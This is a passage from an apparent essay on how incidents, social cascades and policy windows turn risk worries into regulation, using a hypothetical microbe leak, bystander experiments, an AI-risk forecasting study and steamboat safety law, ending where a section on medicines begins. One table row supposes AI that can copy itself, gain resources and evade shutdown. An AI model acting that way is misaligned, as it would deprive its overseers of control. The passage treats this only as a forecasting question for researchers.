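Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs". They think many of these entrepreneurs are sincere, and that their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also point out that the same process can leave the public calm about a serious danger. The spread of a concern is therefore weak evidence that the concern is justified. Alexander's account has the same limitation, since false views can become respectable too.

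To reduce the harm from false alarms, Kuran and Sunstein propose giving officials better information and more protection from sudden public demands:

- A congressional committee would rank risks against one another.
- Agencies would submit their evidence to outside reviewers and weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits. A stronger White House office would check their priorities.
- Courts could strike down rules that agencies could not plausibly show would do more good than harm.
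- A public website would give scientists' current estimate of each risk. It would also compare what people say openly about the risk with what they say anonymously.

More tentatively, they defend laws that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products. They admit that such laws might deter people from reporting real hazards.

These measures do not always hold regulation back. Cost-benefit analysis helped to remove lead from petrol, for example, but regulators had evidence about lead. Reviewers would have little evidence about a new technology whose worst harm has not yet happened, and a demand for proof could delay a justified response as easily as an unjustified one. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticise Sunstein's reliance on expert cost-benefit analysis for a different reason. They argue that disputes about risk are partly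 disputes between cultural worldviews, which the experts' calculations leave out. They concede that this omission may be the best defence of the calculations, since it keeps a divisive quarrel out of the law, but they would prefer procedures that are rational and also respect different worldviews.

### The alarm and the cascade compared

Yudkowsky and Alexander agree that people hold back because of what others might think, but they disagree about what frees people to act. Yudkowsky thinks a single event does, so the number of people speaking out should jump. Alexander credits a series of speakers, none of whom needs to say anything remarkable. On his account, the number should rise step by step without falling back, because each speaker makes it easier for the next.

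The contrast is less sharp in practice. Granovetter's first crowd goes from one rioter to 100 with no outside event, and a reporter who arrived late would see only a jump. The ratchet is also partly an assumption, because nobody who joins can leave in the simplest version of the model, whereas people do leave in Alexander's reverse case.

An incident can also start a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein think a salient event generally sets off an availability cascade, and Granovetter notes that events can change thresholds. The crowd that stalled at one rioter had thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. If an incident makes everyone slightly bolder and lowers every threshold above 0 by one, two people now have a threshold of 1, and they join the instigator. Three rioters are enough for the people whose thresholds are now 2 and 3 to join, and the riot grows until it includes all 100.

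If everyone then forgets the incident and the thresholds return to their old values, nobody has a reason to stop. Even the most cautious person, with a threshold of 99, can see 99 others rioting. This crowd can settle at either one rioter or 100, and a brief shock is enough to move it from the lower number to the higher. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the main finding of Thomas Schelling's work from about the same time was that a group may have several such resting points. An incident that people soon forget could therefore have a lasting effect on what they are willing to say.

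The same incident would have no effect on a crowd of one instigator and 99 people with thresholds of 50, because lowering those thresholds to 49 would still leave only the instigator acting. The size of an incident is thus a poor guide to its effect. Some events may even raise thresholds. Granovetter gives the example of police arriving at a riot, which makes joining riskier but may make it more attractive to people with certain ideologies. One person could also have had the same effect on the stalled crowd as the incident did, since everyone would have followed if either of the people with a threshold of 2 had been willing to act second.

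The most direct way to tell the accounts apart is to compare when people spoke out and in what order. After a fire alarm, obscure and eminent people should start speaking out at about the same time. In a respectability cascade, the eminent should follow the obscure, and the movement should have begun before any incident later credited with starting it. Granovetter suggests inferring people's thresholds from the order in which they join, but he warns that this explains little by itself because it only redescribes what happened. To test Alexander's account, a researcher would have to rank the speakers by an independent measure of standing, such as the posts they held before they spoke. Public statements by AI scientists suit this test because they are signed and dated.

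A simultaneous change does not prove that an alarm sounded. Granovetter quotes the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, reacting to the rain and not to one another. An incident may likewise give each person enough reason to worry even if they had heard the news alone. An experiment could test this by giving some people the news privately and others the same news in front of their peers. If both groups responded equally, common knowledge would not explain their response.

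Anonymous surveys from before an incident would also help. The alarm and the respectability cascade both bring out a concern that people already have, so if hardly anyone was privately concerned beforehand, the incident must have taught people something. Alfour (2026), who started a campaign for the group ControlAI about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, argues similarly in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most of the public and most policymakers have not heard of the risk. Alfour adds that policy organisations care too much about respectability because they think the difficulty is persuading people. But the two explanations can both be true, because people will have fewer chances to hear of a danger if those who know about it keep quiet to protect their reputations.

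Comparing similar incidents from different times provides a further test. If people react little to the first and a comparable one causes an uproar some years later, the later incident alone cannot explain the uproar. A respectability cascade in between could explain the difference, and so could the kind of preparation that Elmore recommends. The order in which people began to speak would help to show which it was.

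## How an incident reaches the political agenda

A worry can become respectable and still lead to nothing, because politicians don't have time for every respectable worry. Political scientists use the word "agenda" for the few problems that officials are seriously attending to. A problem can reach the agenda without any law following. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines policy adoption as the stage when a government selects one of the competing ideas and formally makes it public policy.

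An invented incident helps show where theories of this process differ. Suppose a company uses an engineered microbe to digest waste plastic and keeps it in tanks beside a harbour. One night a tank leaks. The microbe weakens the plastic floats under a ferry pier, and the pier sinks with nobody on it. The company kills the microbe within two weeks and the repairs are cheap, but the story leads the national news. The leak meets all of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event.

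### What the incident seems to signal

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that an accident's influence depends less on its death toll than on what people think it signals about the future. A train crash that kills many people can cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people see it as a sign of worse accidents to come. Slovic found that people judge hazards largely by how much they dread them and by how new and poorly understood the hazards seem. Accidents tend to have the most "signal value" when people rate the hazard high on both.

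Suppose a ferry capsizes on the same night as the leak and drowns forty people. On Slovic's account, the damage to the empty pier could still cause the government more trouble. People learn little about ferries from one more capsizing, but the leak makes them wonder what else the microbe might eat. Slovic concluded that it can be worth spending more to prevent an accident like the leak than its direct damage would justify.

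People can disagree about what the leak signals, though. The company will blame a faulty valve, which is a familiar sort of failure, and its critics will blame the organism. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis use the word "ambiguity" for situations like this, where there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues note in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that even calling an event a crisis is a political act, because people use the label to push an issue onto the agenda or keep it off. The alarm may also be mistaken, as in some availability cascades. Slovic's theory helps predict how much alarm an accident will cause, but it is little help in predicting what law, if any, will follow.

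### Proposals that wait for a problem

Kingdon's theory, which he based on the US federal government, is mainly about that later stage. He thought that policymaking runs as three separate streams. Problems compete for attention in one, specialists develop proposals in another, and the third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. In his view, these activities can happen in any order, whereas in the textbook sequence officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options, and politicians choose the best one. A law becomes possible during a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Most windows close before anyone uses them, as Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016).

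Preparation matters because attention shifts much faster than people can draft a proposal. Supporters of a proposal try it out on others over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Researchers, congressional staff and budget officials object to whatever looks unworkable, too expensive or contrary to their values, and the supporters revise the proposal. Kingdon called this "softening". Policy entrepreneurs, as he called them, then wait for a problem they can attach the revised proposal to. Sometimes the proposal helps create the attention, since policymakers may take a sustained interest in a problem only when they know a solution exists.

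In the harbour example, the response would depend partly on what people had drafted before the leak. Suppose some microbiologists had spent four years on a bill to license every site that holds engineered organisms, and the ministry had already negotiated down its cost. A minister who wanted to look firm could introduce it within a week. Without such a bill, officials would have to start from nothing, and attention would probably move to another story before they finished.

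The law that passes may also have little to do with leaking tanks. Campaigners who have long wanted to ban imports of waste plastic might present their ban as the answer. Petridou and colleagues describe a real case in which COVID-19 led health agencies to coordinate more closely, and policy entrepreneurs used the new arrangements to change treatment for drug addiction.

Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied Kingdon's theory between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. They also ask whether the theory is more than a flexible metaphor. Researchers can use it to explain any outcome afterwards, by saying that the policy window was open if a law passed, or that it closed too soon if none did. The theory is easier to test if a researcher records, before the incident, which proposals were ready and which politicians wanted them.

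### Groups that are ready to use the event

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) puts more weight on who takes up the event. According to Birkland, most focusing events change which issues dominate a field of policy, and they can lead interest groups to mobilise. Some groups then try to widen the argument while others try to contain it. Those who want change can present the event as a policy failure that would not have happened "if only" the government had done something, but they have to keep making that argument after news coverage ends.

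Suppose the harbour has an organised residents' association, with a lawyer and some friendly members of parliament. The association can demand an inquiry, supply witnesses and dispute the company's account of the valve. Without such an association, the company's engineers may be the only witnesses a committee thinks to call, and the same leak would then be treated as a maintenance problem.

The two theories predict different outcomes if the licensing bill is ready but has no organised supporters. On Kingdon's account, one determined official could still get the bill passed, while on Birkland's the leak would probably have little effect. Even organised supporters can fail, because opponents can organise too. Birkland found that Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, partly because its effects were less tangible and partly because nuclear politics was already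 highly polarised.

### Long stability and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why institutions barely change most policies from year to year but occasionally overturn them. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), they and their colleagues attribute it to the limits of attention. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to a small community of specialists, who mostly make small adjustments. A legislature and a president or prime minister can deal with only a few issues at a time, and large changes tend to happen when an issue reaches them.

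Baumgartner and Jones call one of these communities a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. The monopoly depends on a favourable image of the policy that is easy to explain to the public. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical skill, and began to lose it when opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage. A new image attracts new participants, who usually want change. Each institution that takes up the issue gives campaigners another place to press their case, so if one committee turns them away they can try a court or a state government.

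At that point a small change can set off larger ones, which is called positive feedback. The paper's example is American crime policy in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together, Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three rises could not be ranked by importance because each fed the others.

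Before the leak, a small waste-licensing office and the company's engineers might have set the policy on microbes between them, while the microbes were seen as a clean technology that makes rubbish disappear. Afterwards, people picture an organism that destroys piers, and the transport committee, the health ministry and several coastal mayors all claim a say. On this theory, the rules will probably either change very little or be rewritten wholesale, and a response in proportion to the damage is less typical.

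The leak may also deserve less credit than it gets. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, on which a steady trickle of grains produces many small landslides and a few huge ones. A "mighty blow" can cause a punctuation, but so can minor events that add up over years. If three smaller leaks had already made officials uneasy, the sinking pier might be only the last of several events that together caused the change. Simon MacDougall, of the data company ZoomInfo, made a similar point at a conference on AI governance, as *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports. He said that the biggest event does not always lead to new regulation, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all matter. The theory is therefore better at explaining why sudden changes occur than at predicting when the next one will.

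### Why interest fades

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public concern about most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular sequence. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but most of the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public, which is also confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
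3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Some become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, while a newer issue competes for their attention.
5. The problem drops into a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

In the harbour case, the minister promises it will never happen again. Two months later, consultants report that safe tanks would double the price of disposing of plastic, and towns across the country rely on the cheap service. Few people live near a tank, whereas millions would pay higher bills. The pier is back in use, so there is nothing left to film. Downs thought problems were most likely to go through the cycle under these conditions: a minority suffers, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the cause, and the subject is not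 exciting in itself.

Downs explains more specifically than Kingdon why public interest ends. A summary of Kingdon's work by Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, lists several things that can close a policy window, including an apparent fix, a change of personnel and the lack of a single proposal. If Downs is right, attention should last longer when the remedy requires little sacrifice from most people. A leak from tanks that serve only one foreign customer would test this, since voters at home would lose nothing by demanding stricter rules.

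Downs observed that agencies and programmes created at the height of concern almost always survive after interest fades. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise think that new institutions can keep a changed policy in place for years. An inspectorate set up in the month after the leak might still be visiting tanks when hardly anyone remembers the pier. Some later scholars think that Downs paid too little attention to how such institutions can sustain interest, and to how one issue can raise or lower attention to another.

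Downs thought that long-standing conditions such as poverty and smog were usually at their worst before the public noticed them. The problems of a new technology may instead get worse after the public notices them. If the number of tanks is growing, later leaks could be larger, and each could start the cycle again.

### When a shock leads to an international agreement

Suppose now that the microbe drifts down the coast and sinks a pier in a neighbouring country. Around September 2025, the newsletter *The Option Space* compared shocks ranging from Chernobyl to COVID-19 and concluded that they are more likely to produce international agreements when five conditions are already in place:

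- **A capable institution.** Some body must have both technical experts and enough trust among rival governments to bring them together and draft a treaty quickly. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency did so within five months.
- **Clear attribution.** Investigators must be able to show what caused the harm. A genetic marker in the microbe might settle the matter, while a common strain that several companies use would let each blame the others.
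- **Harm across borders.** If only one country suffers, other governments can treat the incident as a domestic failure and learn from it without signing anything.
- **Political alignment.** Governments must see more advantage in cooperating than in competing. A country that hopes to lead the world in plastic-eating microbes has a reason to hold out.
- **An available solution.** Governments need a technical remedy or a set of rules that they can adopt soon, such as a tested design for a sealed tank.

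The last two conditions resemble Kingdon's streams of politics and proposals. The others are more specific to diplomacy, where no government can outvote the rest.

The evidence for this list of conditions is thin. It comes from a few cases, chosen partly because people often cite them in debates about AI, and the list was drawn from the same cases that support it. The newsletter offers it as a rough map, since the conditions overlap. Not all of them seem necessary. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025 even though the origin of COVID-19 remained in dispute. That agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and lacks American participation, so unclear attribution may weaken or delay an agreement without preventing one. Governments also negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any major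 disaster, so a shock is not always needed.

Attribution may be especially hard for some harms from AI. At the conference Bracy reported on, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said it had taken whistleblowers and companies' internal studies to gather enough evidence for action on social media. He expected one-on-one conversations with chatbots to be even harder to study.

### Predictions that history can test

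Together these theories imply that attention will be brief. Press coverage, public concern and hearings should peak soon after an incident and then fall, even if the danger remains, and most new institutions should date from around the peak. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) offers some support for this, finding that government reorganisation was most intense when public concern was at its height or immediately afterwards. Attention that stayed high for years without a new incident would count against the prediction.

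Proposals prepared before an incident should also be more likely to become law. A researcher can test this by checking whether incidents lead to laws more often where a developed proposal already existed than where none did. The comparison has to include failures, such as cases where a proposal was ready but no law followed. Matching a law to a draft from before the incident is not enough, because in most fields somebody has drafted something.

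The direction of change probably depends on who holds power when the incident happens. After a leak, a government that distrusts the waste company might ban the microbe. A government that wants the industry to grow might respond to the same leak with a national licensing law that overrides stricter local rules and protects licensed firms from lawsuits. Either government could present its law as a way to prevent another leak.

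## Experiments and surveys on how people react to signs of danger

Theories of the political agenda mostly explain what happens after an incident has alarmed people. Psychologists and pollsters study whether it alarms them in the first place, but they have studied individuals and small groups much more than governments. Their findings apply to legislatures only by analogy, which works better in some cases than in others.

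### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms relies on an experiment that Latané and Darley (1968) described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about city life and left them in a waiting room with a questionnaire. Smoke then began to puff through a small vent in the wall. The researchers watched through one-way glass and ended the test after six minutes if nobody had come out to report the smoke.

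Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke (75%), typically within two minutes of noticing it. Another ten each sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept filling in the form. In the last version, three real students sat together, and somebody reported the smoke in three of the eight groups.

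If students in the groups of three had spoken up as often as students did when alone, at least one member would have done so in about 98% of the groups. This happened in only 38%, so a fire would have been more likely to go unreported with three people in the room than with one.

The students who had stayed told the researchers that they did not think the smoke was a fire. Some took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Others thought it was smog that the experimenters had added to simulate a city, and two students from different groups suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

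These answers don't fit well with the view that people know something is wrong but are too embarrassed to say so. The students described an honest mistake, in which they saw an ambiguous sign, looked at their calm companions and settled on a harmless explanation. Darley and Latané stressed this ambiguity themselves, pointing out, as Time reported, that smoke seeping from a building may mean a fire or only a broken steam pipe.

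But the students' accounts are not very reliable. Someone who has just sat in a smoky room for six minutes has a motive to say that it never seemed dangerous. The students also said they had paid little attention to the others in the room, which is hard to believe when the presence of two actors cut the reporting rate from 75% to 10%. Embarrassment may also have acted earlier, by discouraging them from looking around or asking a question that would have settled the matter. Students who were with others also took longer to notice the smoke, perhaps because people among strangers keep their eyes on their own work.

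The experiment therefore shows that people are less likely to respond when those around them stay calm, but not how much of the effect comes from fear of looking foolish. The setting also differs from politics in ways that could make legislators either more or less responsive than the students. A parliament has months to call witnesses, and some of its members gain by being the first to raise an alarm. However, the students only had to walk down a corridor to report the smoke, and no business stood to lose money if they did.

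### When onlookers cannot see one another

In a companion experiment, also published in 1968, Darley and Latané had students sit in separate rooms and talk over an intercom. One of the voices was a recording of someone who seemed to be having a seizure. All the students who believed that only they could hear it eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed that four others were listening. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead.

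These students could not see anyone looking calm, so pluralistic ignorance cannot explain the drop. The drop is also much less dangerous for the victim, because if five people each have a 62% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one will help is more than 99%. The groups in the smoky room did far worse than this kind of calculation would predict. The emergencies differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that seeing other people's calm does more harm than knowing that others could act.

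In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) later combined the results of decades of experiments. They confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. They suggested that this was because people recognise dangerous situations as emergencies more quickly, and because other bystanders can provide support when helping is risky.

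This finding fits both explanations of the smoky-room results. When danger is clear, people are less likely to misread it, and they have less reason to fear the embarrassment of a false alarm. For new technologies, it implies that the presence of others should inhibit people most while the evidence is still ambiguous, which is also when Collingridge thought control would be easiest.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Would I be Helped?*, in which Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for instance by making a calming gesture, standing between the two people or pulling an aggressor away. The rate did not differ detectably between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe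 in public. The odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10% with each extra bystander.

Earlier studies had found intervention rates from 11% to 74%, but they mostly relied on police files or on observers in crowded bars, who can easily miss things. Philpot and colleagues used a broad definition of intervention, which may have raised their figure. But their footage had no sound, so they could not count people who only shouted at the fighters to stop. The footage came from nightlife and business districts, so they cannot say whether people elsewhere would do the same.

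The study does not refute the bystander effect, because it did not test whether each person was less willing to help in a crowd. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. The victim was usually helped anyway, because one or two people can stop a fight. Passing a law takes a majority, so a parliament in which a quarter of the members wanted to act might still pass nothing. The conflicts caught on camera were also easy to recognise, so they show little about how people respond to an ambiguous sign of danger such as smoke.

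### Real alarms

Grace doubted that fire alarms work by making it socially safe to leave. An experiment at Monument, an underground railway station in Newcastle, supports her. Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime (1991), in *To Prevent "Panic" in an Underground Emergency*, reported on five evacuation exercises there, each with a different kind of warning. When only a bell rang, passengers were slow to respond, and some were still in the station when the exercise ended after nearly fifteen minutes. When staff used the loudspeakers to explain what was happening and tell people where to go, the station emptied in under six minutes.

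The bell was a fully public signal, since everyone in the station could hear it and could tell that everyone else heard it too. But it did not create common knowledge that people should leave, because nobody could be sure what it meant. The announcements told passengers what was wrong and what to do, and they came from someone in charge. We cannot fully separate the effects of these features using the exercises, because the better announcements had all of them.

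For a technology, the equivalent of the loudspeaker might be a regulator that explains an accident and says what precaution to take. This resembles Kingdon's claim that attention leads to a law only when a proposal is ready. But legislators have to choose between competing proposals, and some of them will deny that there is a danger, whereas passengers can leave without agreeing on a destination and most have no interest in keeping the station open.

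### Near misses that reassure

A near miss reveals a danger and does little harm, but the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that it can reassure people rather than warn them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners on safety checks. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that a flaw had ruined it, and some that the flaw had appeared but a lucky alignment had saved the craft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, and people who read about the lucky escape rated the manager about as highly as those who read about a clean success.

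In another of their experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might wreck it. Everyone had the same information about the chance of damage, but those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, because the near misses made that chance feel less dangerous.

Some near misses make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin distinguished near misses that people see as disasters that did not happen from those they see as disasters that almost happened. People who were told only that a house had come through past hurricanes undamaged became less interested in insuring it, but people who were also given evidence of how close the damage had come did not.

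This gives some experimental support to Gwern's worry that people learn to tolerate small failures, and to Elmore's view that the interpretation of an event decides its effect. The first official account of a near miss may therefore matter a great deal, because the same event can be accurately described as "the safeguards held" or as "one more fault would have killed people."

However, the participants judged invented cases on their own, and nobody argued for either description. After a public near miss, companies and campaigners will compete to describe what happened. The experiments are evidence that framing affects individual judgements, but not of whose framing a committee of legislators will accept.

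### What sceptics say would change their minds

People who disagree about AI often say that events will settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. Its study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

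The two groups read, wrote and argued with one another over eight weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the worried group 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

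The participants also looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. For each event, they estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The table shows each group's median answers for six of these events.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens |
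|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second about ten times larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
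| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

An AI disaster that killed more than 10,000 people would thus leave the median sceptic's estimate at 0.25%. The pair of disasters in the table would multiply that estimate by 13, but it would still be far below the worried group's initial estimate. In that pair, the first disaster kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, kills at least 100,000 or does at least $10 billion.

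The question about self-copying AI was the best single question for reducing disagreement, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents on average. Most of that reduction would come from the worried becoming calmer if evaluators reported no such finding by 2030. An event like the OpenAI break-in of July 2026 would not settle the question, because evaluators would have to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

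Neither group expected to become much more worried if AI solved a famous mathematics problem, such as the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. By their own account, even such an impressive feat would not serve as a fire alarm for them.

Each group's most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was about people like themselves. Sceptics would raise their estimates tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic would not change their estimate if the safety researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think that if people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would persuade you too. They consider this kind of change of belief a more likely explanation than a respectability cascade, which would also fit the results if "respectable" means respectable to one's own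 side.

The answers are unstable. When the worried group spent about ten minutes on the pair of disasters, their median estimate of catastrophe, if both happened, was 37%. After about an hour's thought it was 17%, below the 25% they had started with. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their estimates. The worried group had mostly expected new policies to make little difference, yet three of the six who lowered their estimates during the study said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

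The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it cannot represent the public or a parliament. It also measured belief in an extreme outcome rather than support for rules. Several sceptics said a 1% risk was already far too high, and one thought a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A legislator could remain a sceptic by the study's definition and still vote for strict regulation, or vote to regulate AI after a disaster for reasons unrelated to extinction.

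### Extreme weather and concern about the climate

Climate change provides a larger test of whether experience changes minds, since floods, fires and heatwaves hit only some places. *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* (Howe et al., 2019) reviewed 73 papers on the subject and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme weather on opinion. The papers measured weather and opinion in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

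One of the clearer results comes from *Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern* (David Konisky and colleagues, 2016), which matched American survey answers to records of severe weather nearby. People who had recently experienced such weather were modestly more concerned about climate change, but weather further in the past made no difference. Downs would have expected this, although he was writing about national attention rather than personal experience.

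Politics also affects how people respond to an event. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger, 2020) compared Californian neighbourhoods at different distances from wildfires. Support for environmental ballot measures rose by about five or six percentage points close to a recent fire, mostly in areas that already voted Democratic. The effect was close to zero in strongly Republican areas. This difference fits Elmore's argument about preparation.

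The wildfire study is closer to lawmaking than most of this research, because the voters were deciding on actual measures. But it compares places near a fire with places further away, so it would not detect alarm that was equal across the whole state, and a national parliament might respond to that kind of alarm. It may also be easier to blame an accident on a new technology than to blame a single storm on climate change.

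### Polls about AI

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said "more concerned" was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. It then levelled off, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and happened without any disaster. It cannot be attributed to ChatGPT alone, because GPT-4 and two widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI also appeared between the two polls. The level then stayed high for at least two years. This could be the lasting effect of a brief shock, as in Granovetter's model, or continued contact with AI in daily life may have kept the level high.

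The same difficulty is worse for July 2026. Krueger says concern was already rising that year, so a higher reading in August than in June might only reflect that trend. To isolate the effect of the break-in, a pollster would need several earlier readings with identical wording and would have to ask whether respondents had heard of the incident. Even then, people who follow such news may differ from those who don't.

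A rise in concern would also not show that voters want their representatives to spend time on AI, since people can tell a pollster they are worried and then vote based on food prices. Gallup's question asking Americans to name the country's most important problem is a better guide to what a legislator will hear about. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that at least 15% of Americans would name AI in such a poll at the start of 2030. The sceptics and the worried participants agreed on little else, but both groups gave a median answer of 5%.

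## Technologies regulated after disasters

Governments sometimes pass strict laws on subjects that few voters are following, so polls are a poor guide to legislation. Scholars of regulation more often explain new laws by pointing to disasters. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a common "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public protests, and elected officials respond with a law. The histories of steamboats, medicines, nuclear power and medical research roughly fit this outline. But reformers had usually been at work for years before the disaster, and the first law was often too weak to do much.

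### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats spread along American rivers from the 1810s, and their boilers often exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites the historian Louis Hunter's estimate that the explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. The federal government had never regulated the safety of a private industry. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but their laws applied only to journeys within a single state. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls the state laws virtually ineffective.

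Congress responded to one explosion after another without passing a law. In 1824 the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, and a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers died soon after leaving committee. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, which historians consider the first federal research grant. The institute blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. A bill requiring inspections failed in 1832. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) attributes such delays to opposition from boat owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions, and doubts about whether the Constitution let Congress interfere with private property.

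The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill early in 1838. That April the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and the House then passed the bill. The resulting law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no standard to apply. Inspectors' only pay for the job was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each visit, so many inspections were cursory or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

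Congress tried again in August 1852. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months. That figure may include other kinds of accident, since the data that Langlois and colleagues use imply fewer than 400 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined. Under the new law, the government paid the inspectors. They had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they could order repairs and license engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system (Stein, 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). Many western boat owners supported the change because they would no longer have to pay for inspections.

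Langlois and colleagues estimated the effects of both laws using records from 1825 to 1860. They measured explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew, and adjusted for the age of the boats, crowding and the general trend. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, the rate of explosions was about 65% lower than their model would predict without it.

However, steamboats had been getting safer for decades before 1852. The rate of explosions fell by about 90% between 1825 and 1852, while the number rose from 4 to 16 a year because people travelled so much more. Congress was therefore responding to a growing number of disasters even though the risk per mile was falling. Hunter thought legislators were influenced less by such calculations than by the shock of individual disasters close to home.

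The old trend would have continued to some extent without the law. When Langlois and colleagues projected it forward, the actual rate of explosions was less than a quarter of the projected rate in 1853 but more than half of it in 1860, so the law may mostly have brought forward improvements that would have come later. Better pumps, which kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, also spread shortly before 1852. But the researchers found no similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850, which makes the law a more likely cause than the pumps.

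### Medicines

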